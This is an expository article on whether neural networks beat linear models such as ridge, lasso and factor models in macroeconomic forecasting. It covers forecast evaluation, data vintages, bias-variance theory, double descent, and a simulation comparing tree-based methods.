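# Do neural networks improve macroeconomic forecasts under nonlinearity and regime change?

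## The forecasting problem, the competing models and how forecasts are scored

Macroeconomic forecasting means predicting economy-wide quantities such as output, employment and inflation months or years before statistical agencies report them. Most forecasts used in practice come from linear models, in which a unit change in a predictor always moves the forecast by the same amount. A neural network passes weighted sums of the predictors through nonlinear functions, so it can represent an effect that grows, fades or changes sign with circumstances. Economists have tried neural networks on macroeconomic data since around 1990, and they still disagree about whether they predict better than a linear regression with good protection against fitting noise.

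The case for expecting a gain is strongest around recessions and other upheavals, where the data are thinnest. Much of the evidence comes from two public databases of US series. McCracken and Ng (2016) assembled FRED-MD, a monthly collection that includes production, jobs, prices and interest rates. It lacks gross domestic product (GDP), which the government measures only quarterly, so McCracken and Ng (2021) added a quarterly companion, FRED-QD. As of 2021, FRED-MD held 128 series, most starting in January 1959, and FRED-QD held 248, most starting in the first quarter of that year. By mid-2026, a series that starts in 1959 covers a little over 800 months, or about 270 quarters. With four lags of each quarterly series, a forecaster has almost a thousand candidate predictors for 270 outcomes. The United States had only nine recessions between 1960 and 2020, and relations that held in 1965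 may no longer hold.

### The direct forecast

Nearly all the studies that compare networks with linear models pose the problem in the same form:

$$y_{t+h} = f(x_t) + e_{t+h}$$

Here $y_{t+h}$ is the outcome $h$ months or quarters ahead (the forecast horizon), $x_t$ is everything the forecaster uses at date $t$, $f$ is the rule that turns $x_t$ into a forecast, and $e_{t+h}$ is the unpredictable remainder. For a series that grows over time, such as industrial production, Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2019), in *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, forecast its average growth over the horizon, $(1/h)\ln(Y_{t+h}/Y_t)$. At date $T$, a forecaster can estimate $f$ only from pairs of predictors and outcomes whose outcome has already happened, so the newest predictors usable for estimation date from $T-h$.

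This is the direct method, and it requires a separate $f$ for every horizon. The older alternative is to estimate a one-step rule and apply it repeatedly, which is easy if the rule is linear. Kock and Teräsvirta (2010) explain in *Forecasting with nonlinear time series models* that a forecaster using a nonlinear rule cannot simply feed the one-step forecast back in, because the average of a nonlinear function generally differs from the function evaluated at the average. The correct forecast requires numerical integration or simulation over the possible shocks in between. The direct method avoids this, which partly explains its popularity with users of machine learning.

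### Nonlinearity, recurring regimes and structural breaks

A fixed linear $f$ can fail for different reasons, and a more flexible $f$ helps with only some of them.

Nonlinearity means that the effect of a predictor depends on its own level or on other predictors. For example, if the credit spread, the extra interest that firms pay over the government's rate, rises from one percentage point to two, hiring may barely change. A rise from five to six, when banks are already turning borrowers away, may set off layoffs. The same function $f$ describes both cases and does not change over time.

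A recurring regime is a state of the economy with its own dynamics that goes away and comes back. Unemployment tends to drift down slowly in expansions and to jump in recessions, after which the slow drift resumes. Economists had models for this long before deep learning. The plainest in Kock and Teräsvirta's survey is the switching regression, which uses one set of coefficients when some observable variable $s_t$ (last quarter's growth, say) lies below a threshold $c$, and another set when it lies above:

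$$y_t = \begin{cases} a_1'z_t + e_t & \text{if } s_t \le c \\ a_2'z_t + e_t & \text{if } s_t > c \end{cases}$$

In this formula $z_t$ holds the predictors, including past values of $y$. A smooth-transition model replaces the jump at $c$ with an S-shaped curve. A Markov-switching model treats the regime as unobservable, with fixed probabilities of moving between regimes. If $s_t$ is among the predictors, a recurring regime is another nonlinear function of $x_t$, and a flexible model can in principle learn it from past recessions. A hidden regime is harder to learn because the model can infer it only from its effects on the data.

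A structural break is a lasting change in $f$. As employment moves from factories to services, a given fall in industrial production goes with a smaller fall in total employment than it once did, and the old ratio does not return. No function of $x_t$ alone can fit both periods if the same $x_t$ led to different outcomes before and after the break. Adding the calendar date to the predictors formally turns a break into a nonlinearity. Kock and Teräsvirta point out, for example, that a smooth-transition model with time as its switching variable is a linear model whose coefficients change along a fixed path. But a date variable can fit only the breaks in the training data.

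The distinction is clear in theory but often unclear in a sample with nine recessions. A forecaster who sees a relation fail in one of them may have no way of knowing whether the relation is nonlinear, an earlier regime has returned, or the relation has changed permanently.

### The linear rivals

The usual benchmark is the autoregression (AR), which predicts a series from its own past and nothing else:

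$$y_{t+h} = c + \rho_1 y_t + \rho_2 y_{t-1} + \dots + \rho_p y_{t-p+1} + e_{t+h}$$

A factor model brings in the other hundred-odd series, after first boiling them down. It treats each series in the panel $X_t$ as a mixture of a few common components $F_t$ plus something of its own, and then adds those components to the autoregression:

$$X_t = \Lambda F_t + u_t, \qquad y_{t+h} = c + \sum_{j}\rho_j\, y_{t-j} + \sum_{j}\beta_j' F_{t-j} + e_{t+h}$$

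Forecasters usually estimate $F_t$ by principal components, the weighted averages of the series that account for as much of their joint movement as possible.

Ridge regression and the lasso keep every series and restrain the coefficients instead. Both minimise the squared errors plus a penalty:

$$\text{ridge: } \min_\beta \sum_t (y_{t+h} - x_t'\beta)^2 + \lambda \sum_k \beta_k^2 \qquad\quad \text{lasso: } \min_\beta \sum_t (y_{t+h} - x_t'\beta)^2 + \lambda \sum_k |\beta_k|$$

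The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a single predictor whose squared values add up to $n$, and an ordinary least-squares coefficient $b > 0$, ridge gives $b \cdot n/(n+\lambda)$, which shrinks $b$ proportionally but never to zero. The lasso gives $b - \lambda/(2n)$, or zero if that difference is negative. Ridge therefore keeps all the predictors with shrunken coefficients, while the lasso drops many of them. Both can be used with more predictors than observations, where ordinary least squares has no unique solution.

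These methods tend to give similar forecasts on macroeconomic data. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites De Mol and co-authors, who showed that ridge and factor models become equivalent in large samples when the predictors move closely together, as economic series do. De Mol and co-authors also found that the lasso predicts about as well, though its choice of predictors is unstable.

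If a neural network that uses 128 series forecasts better than an autoregression, the improvement may come from the extra series, which a linear model could also use. Only an improvement over ridge regression, the lasso or a factor model with the same data is evidence that nonlinearity helps.

### The network and other flexible models

The simplest feed-forward network has one hidden layer of $q$ units:

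$$f(x_t) = c + \sum_{j=1}^{q} \gamma_j\, a(w_j'x_t + b_j)$$

Each unit takes a weighted sum of the predictors, shifts it by $b_j$ and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function $a$, the activation function. The network's output is a weighted sum of the results. With the logistic function $a(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$, a unit acts as a soft switch, close to 0 when its weighted sum is low and close to 1 when it is high. One unit might switch on when credit spreads are wide and housing starts are falling, and a negative $\gamma_j$ would then lower the employment forecast. Kock and Teräsvirta add a linear term $\delta'x_t$, so the network reduces to the linear model when every $\gamma_j$ is zero. They caution that leaving this term out may not always be sensible for time series.

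With enough hidden units, such a network can approximate almost any smooth relation as closely as one likes, but this does not guarantee that 270 quarters of data are enough to find the right weights. A network with 130 inputs and 8 hidden units already has 1,057 parameters. Deeper networks feed the output of one hidden layer into the next. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) uses one with three layers of 400 units each. There are 320,000 connections between those layers alone, while the training data for the first forecasts run from 1961 to early 2007, fewer than 190 quarters. With so little data, the network has to be regularised by a ridge-type penalty on the weights, by dropout (switching off random units during training) or by stopping the training early. A more flexible $f$ can come closer to the true relation, but its estimate depends more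 on the accidents of the sample, which statisticians call the trade-off between bias and variance. Developers of pretrained forecasting networks try to avoid the shortage of data altogether by training a network once on very many series before applying it to a new one.

Three other flexible methods appear beside networks in most comparisons.

A regression tree splits the data into groups by thresholds, such as whether the spread was above 3 or payroll growth was below zero, and predicts the average past outcome in each group. A single tree is unstable because a few changed observations can rearrange all its splits. A random forest therefore grows several hundred trees, each on a random subsample of the dates and with a random subset of predictors considered at every split, and averages their predictions.

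Boosted trees also combine many trees, but in sequence. Each new tree is small and fits the errors left by the earlier ones, and the algorithm adds only a fraction of its prediction to the running total. Training stops when accuracy on held-out data no longer improves.

One can write a ridge forecast as a weighted sum over past dates, with each date entering through the similarity of its predictors to today's. Kernel ridge regression replaces the linear measure of similarity with a nonlinear one, commonly $K(x,x') = \exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is near 1 when two dates have almost the same predictors and near 0 when their predictors are far apart. The forecast is then nonlinear but still has an exact solution, so the forecaster avoids the iterative optimisation that networks need.

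### Switching the nonlinearity off

A network differs from a ridge regression in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say what caused a gain or a loss. The activation function offers a way to isolate one of them. Chi and colleagues use the leaky ReLU, a line with a kink at zero:

$$a(v) = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } v \ge 0 \\ \alpha v & \text{if } v < 0 \end{cases}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ it cuts off all negative values, a strong nonlinearity. At $\alpha = 1$ the kink disappears and $a(v) = v$. Put that into the network formula, with the $w_j$ stacked as the rows of a matrix $W$, and it collapses:

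$$f(x_t) = c + \gamma'(Wx_t + b) = (c + \gamma'b) + (W'\gamma)'x_t$$

This is a linear regression with coefficients $\beta = W'\gamma$. Each extra layer multiplies in another matrix, and the product of matrices is a matrix, so a network with linear activations is a linear model at any depth.

As Chi and colleagues mention, adding a hidden layer changes the regularisation even when the network is linear. In the simplest case, a linear network has one predictor, one hidden unit and a penalty $\lambda(w^2 + \gamma^2)$ on its two weights, so its effective coefficient is $\beta = \gamma w$. For a given $\beta$, the penalty is smallest when the two weights are equal in size, and it then equals $2\lambda|\beta|$. A ridge penalty on $\beta$ would be $\lambda\beta^2$. The network therefore shrinks its coefficient as the lasso does, although the penalty on its weights has the form of ridge. A clean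 test of nonlinearity therefore holds the layers, the penalty and the data fixed and changes only $\alpha$.

### Training, validation and test samples

A model with a thousand parameters can fit past data almost perfectly and still predict badly. It should therefore be judged by its out-of-sample forecasts, which are forecasts of observations that the forecaster did not use to estimate or choose the model.

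Researchers produce such forecasts by estimating the model on data up to, say, January 1980, forecasting the following month, then moving one month on and repeating. The training sample either keeps its starting date and grows (an expanding window) or keeps its length by dropping the oldest observation as each new one is added (a rolling window). Goulet Coulombe and colleagues chose the expanding window because flexible models have noisy estimates and need as much data as possible. A rolling window reduces the influence of old relations sooner, which helps after a structural break, but it leaves a smaller sample. The choice of window affects how a network compares with a ridge regression, yet most studies use only one.

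The forecaster estimates the weights on the training sample and chooses the hyperparameters (the penalty $\lambda$ and the numbers of layers, units and lags) on a validation sample. Chi and colleagues tried networks with no, one or two hidden layers, widths of 2, 4 or 8 units, three values of $\alpha$ and 40 penalties, and kept the combination with the smallest forecast errors for 1980 to 1999. They then scored that combination on a test sample beginning in 2000, re-estimating the weights each month. The validation errors are too low to report as a measure of accuracy, because the winning combination won partly by happening to suit those particular months. This bias grows with the number of combinations tried, which is usually largest for networks.

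A forecaster can tune the model repeatedly within the training sample instead of using one long validation period. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues did this every two years, using two methods. One holds out the last 25% of the training sample. The other, five-fold cross-validation, splits the training sample into five parts and predicts each part from the other four. Their test period, 1980 to 2017, covers 456 months at every horizon, about as long as tests in this field get.

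### Relative RMSE and the Diebold–Mariano test

The standard score is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared forecast error. Dividing a model's RMSE by the benchmark's gives the relative RMSE:

$$\text{relative RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_t (y_t - \hat y_t^{\,\text{model}})^2}{\sum_t (y_t - \hat y_t^{\,\text{benchmark}})^2}}$$

A value of 0.90 means the model's errors are 10% smaller than the benchmark's. Some studies report squared errors without taking the root, so the same result appears as 0.81, a 19% reduction.

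An invented example with four quarters of GDP growth, in per cent, shows how the number behaves.

| Quarter | Actual | AR forecast | Network forecast | AR squared error | Network squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The autoregression's RMSE is $\sqrt{19/4} = 2.18$ and the network's is $\sqrt{16/4} = 2$, a relative RMSE of 0.92. The network scores better overall only because of the recession quarter. It did worse in the other three, and without the recession quarter the ratio would be 2. The result also depends on the benchmark. If a ridge regression had a relative RMSE of 0.88 against the same autoregression, the network would still be more accurate than the autoregression but less accurate than ridge, with a ratio of $0.92/0.88 = 1.05$.

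Could a ratio of 0.92 be luck? The usual answer comes from a test that Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, proposed. Let $r_t$ be the benchmark's squared error minus the model's at date $t$, so that a positive value favours the model, and let $\bar r$ be its average over $T$ forecasts. The statistic is

$$DM = \frac{\bar r}{\sqrt{\hat V / T}}, \qquad V = \gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma_k$$

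where $\gamma_0$ is the variance of $r_t$ and $\gamma_k$ its covariance with its own value $k$ periods earlier. A statistic beyond about ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The covariances are there because forecast errors come in runs, above all at longer horizons: two forecasts of growth over the next year, made a quarter apart, share three quarters of their outcome.

In the example, $r_t$ equals −3, −3, 12 and −3. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 7.5, so, ignoring the covariances, $DM = 0.75/(7.5/\sqrt{4}) = 0.2$, which is far from significant. If quarters like these four recurred in random order, the forecaster would need about 290 of them, more than seventy years, to expect a statistic of 1.96. Real gains can be steadier, but the calculation illustrates why so many published differences between networks and linear models are not significant, and why Goulet Coulombe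 treats results from the 13 to 17 quarters after the pandemic as only suggestive.

The Diebold–Mariano test also averages over the whole period, so two models can come out equal even if each is more accurate at different times. Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, built a version that uses short moving windows. They applied it to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly US survey of economists' forecasts, and found that the professionals beat autoregressions and no-change forecasts mainly in recessions and were about as accurate as them in calmer times. An insignificant Diebold–Mariano statistic is therefore weak evidence that a model offers no improvement in a downturn.

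### Data vintages

Testing a model on today's data for past periods gives it information that forecasters didn't have at the time, because statistical agencies revise their figures, sometimes for decades. A data vintage is the data as they stood on a given date. Croushore and Stark (2001), in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, compiled the first large collection of vintages for the United States. A later survey, *Forecasting with Real-Time Macroeconomic Data* (Croushore, 2005), illustrates how much vintages can differ. The first estimate of annualised output growth for the first quarter of 1977 was 5.2%. The estimate was as high as 9.6% in vintages from 1981 and 1982, and 4.9% in those from around 2004.

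The best warning about revised data in Croushore's survey concerns the index of leading indicators, which the US Commerce Department published as an early sign of recessions. In the December 1989 vintage, the index turns down for the recession that began in November 1973, but in the September 1974 vintage, ten months into that recession, it was still rising steadily. After the index failed to signal the recession, the department changed both its data and the way it was calculated. A model trained on the later vintage would therefore use a working predictor that no forecaster could have had in 1974.

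Revisions alter the forecasts of linear and flexible models alike, by changing the predictors fed into the model, its coefficients and sometimes its specification, such as the number of lags. It is less clear whether revised data favour flexible models in particular. Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, trained four traditional and four machine-learning models of US inflation on revised data and again on vintages, and found small differences in accuracy, almost none of them significant. The predictors that mattered in a random forest did change. With revised data it relied heavily on the price index for personal consumption expenditures, while with vintages it made almost no use of that index and used current consumer prices instead. None of the eight models was a neural network. Revised data could also matter more for output and employment, because the consumer price index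 hardly changes after its first release, whereas by Agyekum and Obese's count agencies revised each monthly payroll figure about 13 times on average and each GDP figure about 10 times.

Real-time tests are possible with FRED-MD. *MACROCAST* (2026) describes one that forecasts from each month's vintage, starting with August 1999, which has 112 series, and measures errors against the vintage published about six months after the target date. The FRED-QD archive on the St. Louis Fed's *FRED-MD and FRED-QD* page begins only in May 2018, so a study that uses it to simulate forecasts of the 2008 recession must use revised data unless the researchers rebuild the old vintages series by series. Many studies, including those by Chi and colleagues and by Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, use one late vintage throughout, so their forecasts draw on revisions that were not available at the time.

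## What flexibility costs in short and noisy samples: theory and simulation

A flexible model is harder to estimate, and how much accuracy it loses as a result depends on the sample size, the amount of noise and the strength of the regularisation.

### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose that the outcome is $y = f(x) + e$, where $e$ is an unpredictable shock with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. A forecaster estimates $\hat f$ from a training sample. With other shocks in that sample, the same method would have given a somewhat different $\hat f$. Let $\bar f$ be the average over all the samples that could have occurred. The error on a new observation is then

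$$y - \hat f(x) = e + [f(x) - \bar f(x)] + [\bar f(x) - \hat f(x)]$$

Now square both sides and average over samples and over the new shock. The cross products drop out, because $e$ has mean zero and is independent of the training sample, and because the last bracket averages to zero by the definition of $\bar f$. This leaves

$$E\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big] = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{[f(x)-\bar f(x)]^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{E\big[(\hat f(x)-\bar f(x))^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

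No model can reduce the noise. A more flexible one usually trades squared bias for variance.

Suppose that GDP growth averages 3% in ordinary quarters and 2% when credit spreads are wide, and that the shocks have a standard deviation of 3 points. A rigid forecaster ignores spreads and always predicts the average of the past 250 quarters. A flexible forecaster uses separate averages for ordinary quarters and quarters with wide spreads. If spreads were wide in 25 of the 250 quarters, the rigid forecast for such a quarter is 0.9 points too high on average, which gives a squared bias of 0.81 and a variance of 9/250, or 0.04. The flexible forecast is better, with no bias and a variance of 9/25, or 0.36. But if spreads were wide in only five quarters, the squared bias of the rigid forecast is 0.96 and the variance of the flexible one is 9/5, or 1.8. The rigid forecast is then more accurate by about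 4% in RMSE, even though it ignores a real effect. The break-even point is about ten quarters with wide spreads.

The variance also grows with the number of coefficients. For ordinary least squares with $N$ normally distributed predictors and $T$ observations, Carriero, Huber and Pettenuzzo (2026), in *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting*, give it as $\sigma^2 N/(T-N-1)$. With 250 quarters of data, five predictors add 2% to the noise variance. Using 130 predictors adds 109%, so the expected squared error more than doubles even if the true relation is exactly linear. The historical average would then forecast better unless the predictors explain more than half of the outcome's variance. With 770 months of data, the same 130-predictor regression adds 20%, and that threshold falls to 17%. These figures exclude the error from estimating any nonlinearity.

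### What universal approximation theorems leave out

Chi and colleagues cite a 1989 theorem by Hornik and co-authors, the formal basis for saying that networks can approximate almost any smooth relation. The theorem is usually stated for continuous functions on a bounded region of predictor values. It implies that a large enough network can have negligible bias in the decomposition.

The universal approximation theorem shows that a network with enough hidden units and the best possible weights can closely approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. It doesn't establish how many hidden units are enough or how many observations it takes to find those weights, and it doesn't cover predictor values outside the region, such as those of spring 2020. Polynomials of sufficiently high degree can also approximate any such function, but few economists would trust a polynomial of degree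 20 to forecast GDP.

The amount of data needed can grow very quickly with the number of predictors. A rule that only distinguishes high from low values of ten predictors has $2^{10}$ = 1,024 cases, more than the number of months since 1959. A network's units respond to weighted sums of the predictors, so data from one case also inform its estimates for others, and it does not have to estimate each case separately. This helps only if the true relation has a similar form.

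### How a network with 4,737 parameters can behave like a small model

Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović (2021), in *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?*, forecast the British economy with a network that has hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. If its inputs were the 130 US predictors that Chi and colleagues use, it would have

$$(130\times 32+32)+(32\times 16+16)+(16+1) = 4{,}192+528+17 = 4{,}737$$

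parameters. That is about six for each of the 770 months of US data, or 19 for each of 250 quarters. Adding two lags of every predictor would nearly triple the total.

By the standards of ordinary least squares this is hopeless, but the raw count exaggerates the flexibility of a regularised model. A better measure is the effective degrees of freedom, which Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, define as

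$$\text{EDF} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_t \text{Cov}(y_t, \hat y_t)$$

The covariance shows how far a fitted value moves with the observed outcome, noise included. In ordinary least squares the sum equals the number of coefficients. In ridge regression it equals

$$\text{EDF} = 1 + \sum_j \frac{v_j}{v_j + z}$$

where $v_j$ is the variance of the $j$-th principal component of the predictors, $z$ is the penalty per observation, and the 1 stands for the intercept. A component whose variance is far above $z$ counts as almost a full parameter, and one far below $z$ counts as almost nothing.

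The component variances of 130 standardised series add up to 130. If the five largest components have variances of 40, 12, 9, 6 and 5, and the other 125 share the rest equally, each of those 125 has a variance of 0.46. With $z = 5$, the five large components contribute 3.3 effective parameters and the 125 small ones contribute 10.6. Including the intercept, a regression on all 130 predictors then has about 15 effective parameters.

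Neural networks have no equally simple formula, but the usual ways of regularising them have similar effects. A penalty on the weights pulls the network towards a constant forecast. Chi and colleagues explain that with an infinite penalty the forecast ignores the predictors and has no variance, while with no penalty the network fits both signal and noise. With logistic activations, small weights also keep each unit on the nearly straight middle part of its curve, so a heavily penalised network is close to a linear model. The (leaky) ReLU keeps its kink however small the weights are.

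Early stopping works because training fits some patterns before others. In a linear model that starts from zero coefficients, $k$ steps of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ fit a fraction $1-(1-\eta v_j)^k$ of component $j$, where $v_j$ is its variance. With $\eta = 0.01$ and the variances above, ten steps fit 99% of the largest component and 5% of each small one. Stopping there has much the same effect as a ridge penalty. This calculation is only a guide to nonlinear networks. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues trained for at most 100 passes through the data and stopped earlier if the validation error had not improved for 20 passes.

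They also averaged five separately trained networks. If each forecast has variance $s$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, the average of $m$ forecasts has variance

$$s\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

Averaging five networks with a correlation of 0.6 between them removes 32% of the variance, and averaging infinitely many would remove only 40%. Averaging reduces the variance that comes from random starting weights and training order, but not the variance that comes from the short sample, because all the networks learn from the same recessions.

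These techniques can make a network with thousands of weights usable on a few hundred observations. Chi and colleagues found shrinkage essential when forecasting unemployment. But the techniques reduce variance by giving up some of the flexibility that motivated using a network.

### Why ridge regression is a strong rival

In the example with 130 series, ridge regression keeps 89% of the least-squares effect of the largest component, half of the effect of the fifth, and 8% of the effect of each small one. A factor model with five factors would keep the first five components' effects in full and drop the rest. Ridge is therefore a smoothed version of a factor model, and the forecaster does not have to choose the number of factors.

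Ridge regression and factor models become more alike as the dataset grows. If a few common factors drive all the series, the variance of the common components grows roughly in proportion to the number of series, while the variance of the remaining components stays bounded. A penalty that rises more slowly than the number of series will then barely affect the common components but suppress each of the others. This is the intuition for the equivalence that De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin established in 2008.

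The same structure explains why keeping many weak predictors tends to work better than selecting a few. Suppose 20 series each equal the common factor plus independent noise with the same variance as the factor. The factor then accounts for half the variance of any single series but 95% of the variance of their average, because averaging cancels most of the noise. A method that selects one series discards the information in the other 19, and chance largely determines which one it selects. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021) tested this with a model that can both drop predictors and shrink the coefficients of those it keeps. According to Chi and colleagues, that study found that shrinkage rather than selection was the key to better forecasts.

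Liao, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization*, prove that if a few hidden factors drive both the outcome and the predictors, the best linear forecast spreads its weight over many predictors. As informative predictors accumulate, the sum of its squared coefficients shrinks towards zero and its accuracy approaches that of a forecaster who knows the factors. The proof assumes that a predictor helps only through the common factors. If the outcome depends directly on one particular series, a forecast from a few predictors can be right.

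The benchmark for a neural network is therefore a linear ridge model that already captures the common movement of 130 series with perhaps 15 effective parameters. The network improves on ridge only if the nonlinearity it captures reduces squared bias by more than its flexibility increases variance.

### Double descent and the virtue of complexity

Some researchers argue that very large models can escape this trade-off. The variance of a linear regression rises sharply as the number of predictors $N$ approaches the number of observations $T$, the point at which the model can fit every training observation exactly. Beyond that point, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit perfectly. A common choice is the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, known as the ridgeless solution because ridge regression converges to it as the penalty goes to zero. With still more predictors, this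 solution spreads the fit over more and smaller coefficients, and the forecast error falls again. Belkin and co-authors described this pattern, known as double descent, in 2019. Overfitting is called benign when the error falls nearly to the noise level despite a perfect fit to the training data.

The simplest case has unrelated predictors of equal variance. Write $\gamma = N/T$ for the ratio of predictors to observations and $S$ for the variance of $f(x)$, the predictable part of the outcome. For $\gamma > 1$ and large samples, the expected squared error is

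$$\sigma^2 + S\left(1-\frac{1}{\gamma}\right) + \frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1}$$

The middle term is the squared bias, which arises because $T$ observations identify the coefficients in only $T$ of $N$ directions, so the model recovers a fraction $1/\gamma$ of the signal. The last term is the variance. It is 25 times the noise at $\gamma = 1.04$ and only 0.11 times the noise at $\gamma = 10$, where the model misses 90% of the signal. A constant forecast has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2 + S$. The very large model beats it only if $S/\sigma^2$ exceeds $\gamma/(\gamma-1)$, which requires the predictors to explain more than half of the outcome's variance. A falling error past the threshold therefore doesn't prove that the model has found a signal, since its forecasts may just be approaching the constant forecast.

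Correlated predictors make better results possible. Carriero and colleagues build on conditions that Bartlett and co-authors derived in 2020, which require the signal to lie in a few high-variance components and the remaining components to be far more numerous than the observations and similar in variance. The fit then recovers the signal from the strong components and spreads the noise thinly over the weak ones. Macroeconomic data plausibly meet the requirement about strong components. The requirement about weak components is that $TC/(N-k)$ be close to zero, where $T$ is the number of observations, $N$ the number of series and $k$ the number of factors, and $C$ equals 1 if the weak components all have the same variance and is larger otherwise. With 260 quarters, 240 series and eight factors, the ratio is at least 1.1. With 798 months and 122 series, it is at least 7. Carriero and colleagues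 therefore conclude that the US databases are too small for benign overfitting to arise on its own.

In finance, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) argue in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* that models with more parameters than observations predict US stock market returns better than simple ones. They turned 15 predictors into as many as 12,000 random features, each a sine or cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the predictors, and estimated a ridge regression on windows as short as 12 months. This amounts to a neural network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and fixed. In an earlier version of the paper, they attributed the gains largely to the models' ability to predict recessions.

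Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, offers a different explanation. With thousands of features and 12 observations, the forecast becomes a weighted average of the 12 past returns, with more weight on months whose predictors resemble today's. Because the window is so short, these are mostly the most recent months. The method therefore forecasts that recent returns will continue, and its forecasts are closer to zero when the predictors have been volatile. When Nagel applied it to artificial data in which returns tend to reverse, it still forecast continuation and performed poorly.

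Guo and colleagues repeated the exercise on data from 1927 to 2020, this time with an intercept and features centred on their means. The model with 12,000 features and no penalty was slightly less accurate than the plain average of the previous 12 months, both before and after 1975. When they selected the penalty by validation, the result was the largest available penalty in 48% of months. They also replaced the predictors with blocks from randomly chosen dates, which should destroy any predictive value. The original model's return per unit of risk was only at the 33rd percentile of 100 such runs. According to Guo and colleagues, Kelly and Malamud argued in a 2025 response to the criticism that strategies based on the volatility of the predictors describe the model better than a bet on recent returns does. In a related asset-pricing problem, *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) reports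 that a model with few nonzero coefficients overtook the ridgeless one only after parameters outnumbered observations by more than 1,000 to one.

The criticism considerably weakens the evidence from finance, but it leaves open whether very large models can forecast output and employment well. Monthly stock returns are close to unpredictable, whereas employment growth has a large predictable component. Nagel's explanation also suggests that a very large model could appear to forecast a persistent series such as the unemployment rate well without using its predictors at all, because a weighted average of recent outcomes is a respectable forecast of such a series. A test would therefore need to compare the model with at least an autoregression.

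Carriero and colleagues call their study the first illustration of double descent in macroeconomic forecasting. They trained linear models on the first 399 months of FRED-MD and tested them on the last 399. They started with an autoregression and added principal components one at a time until they had used all 122 series. To go beyond 399 parameters, they added synthetic copies of the data that keep the estimated common factors and replace the rest with fresh random noise. The forecast errors for industrial production, unemployment, inflation and personal income all rose sharply near 399 parameters and then fell.

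They also prove that, as the number of copies grows, the forecast converges to kernel ridge regression. The kernel that measures the similarity of two dates is the inner product of their estimated common components, so the limit is in effect a ridge regression on the factors, and the forecast is still linear in them. In rolling forecasts from 1969 to 2025, this model, with an autoregressive term added, beat an ordinary factor model for 92% of monthly series one month ahead, with a mean improvement of about 1% in RMSE. One quarter ahead, the figures were 96% and 5%. The training windows were only 120 months or 40 quarters, and the benchmark estimated coefficients on up to 20 factors without a penalty. These results are good evidence for shrinkage, but they don't show that a very large model beats a well-tuned ridge regression, because the comparison didn't include one.

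Liao and colleagues instead add random predictors to a ridgeless regression. If the matrix $X$ holds the real predictors and $M$ the random ones, the fit depends on $XX' + MM'$. With many independent random columns, $MM'$ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which is also what a ridge penalty adds. For GDP growth across countries, the mean squared error settled near 1.0, against 20.24 for the original 60 predictors alone. They report that the method also beat ridge regression, the lasso and principal components, both here and in forecasts of US inflation and stock returns. But comparing growth across countries is a different task from predicting the next recession in one country. They also show that the method fails for a series' own lags, because a ridgeless autoregression with $p$ lags gives exactly the same forecast as one with $T-p$ lags.

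The demonstrations of double descent for output and employment therefore concern linear models, and they work by recreating ridge regression. Neither study shows that a very large neural network forecasts better than a medium-sized one. Goulet Coulombe's network, with three layers of 400 units, has far more parameters than observations, but results for one size cannot show a second descent.

### Simulations with known answers

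In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true relation and can therefore measure how much flexibility reduces accuracy. *LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) reports a simulation of a new method before applying it to US data. The method, also called LGB+, is a form of boosting that considers two corrections at every step: a small tree and a linear regression on one predictor. It keeps whichever better predicts observations left out of that step. A variant alternates between blocks of trees and linear corrections on a fixed schedule.

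The simulation has eight data-generating processes, each with normally distributed noise and six predictors drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Training samples have 250, 500 or 1,000 observations, and the signal-to-noise ratio $S/\sigma^2$ is 0.5, 1 or 2. The best attainable out-of-sample $R^2$, the share of the outcome's variance that the forecasts explain, is therefore 0.33, 0.50 or 0.67. Goulet Coulombe compares ordinary least squares (OLS), a random forest, the boosted-tree program LightGBM and both versions of LGB+. The simulation includes neither a neural network nor ridge regression.

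The table gives the average $R^2$ in the hardest and the easiest setting, with LGB+ in the version where trees and linear corrections compete.

| Process | OLS, 250 obs., ratio 0.5 | Forest | LightGBM | LGB+ | OLS, 1,000 obs., ratio 2 | Forest | LightGBM | LGB+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Product-Log | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
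| Mixture | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Friedman 1 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Trig-Log | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
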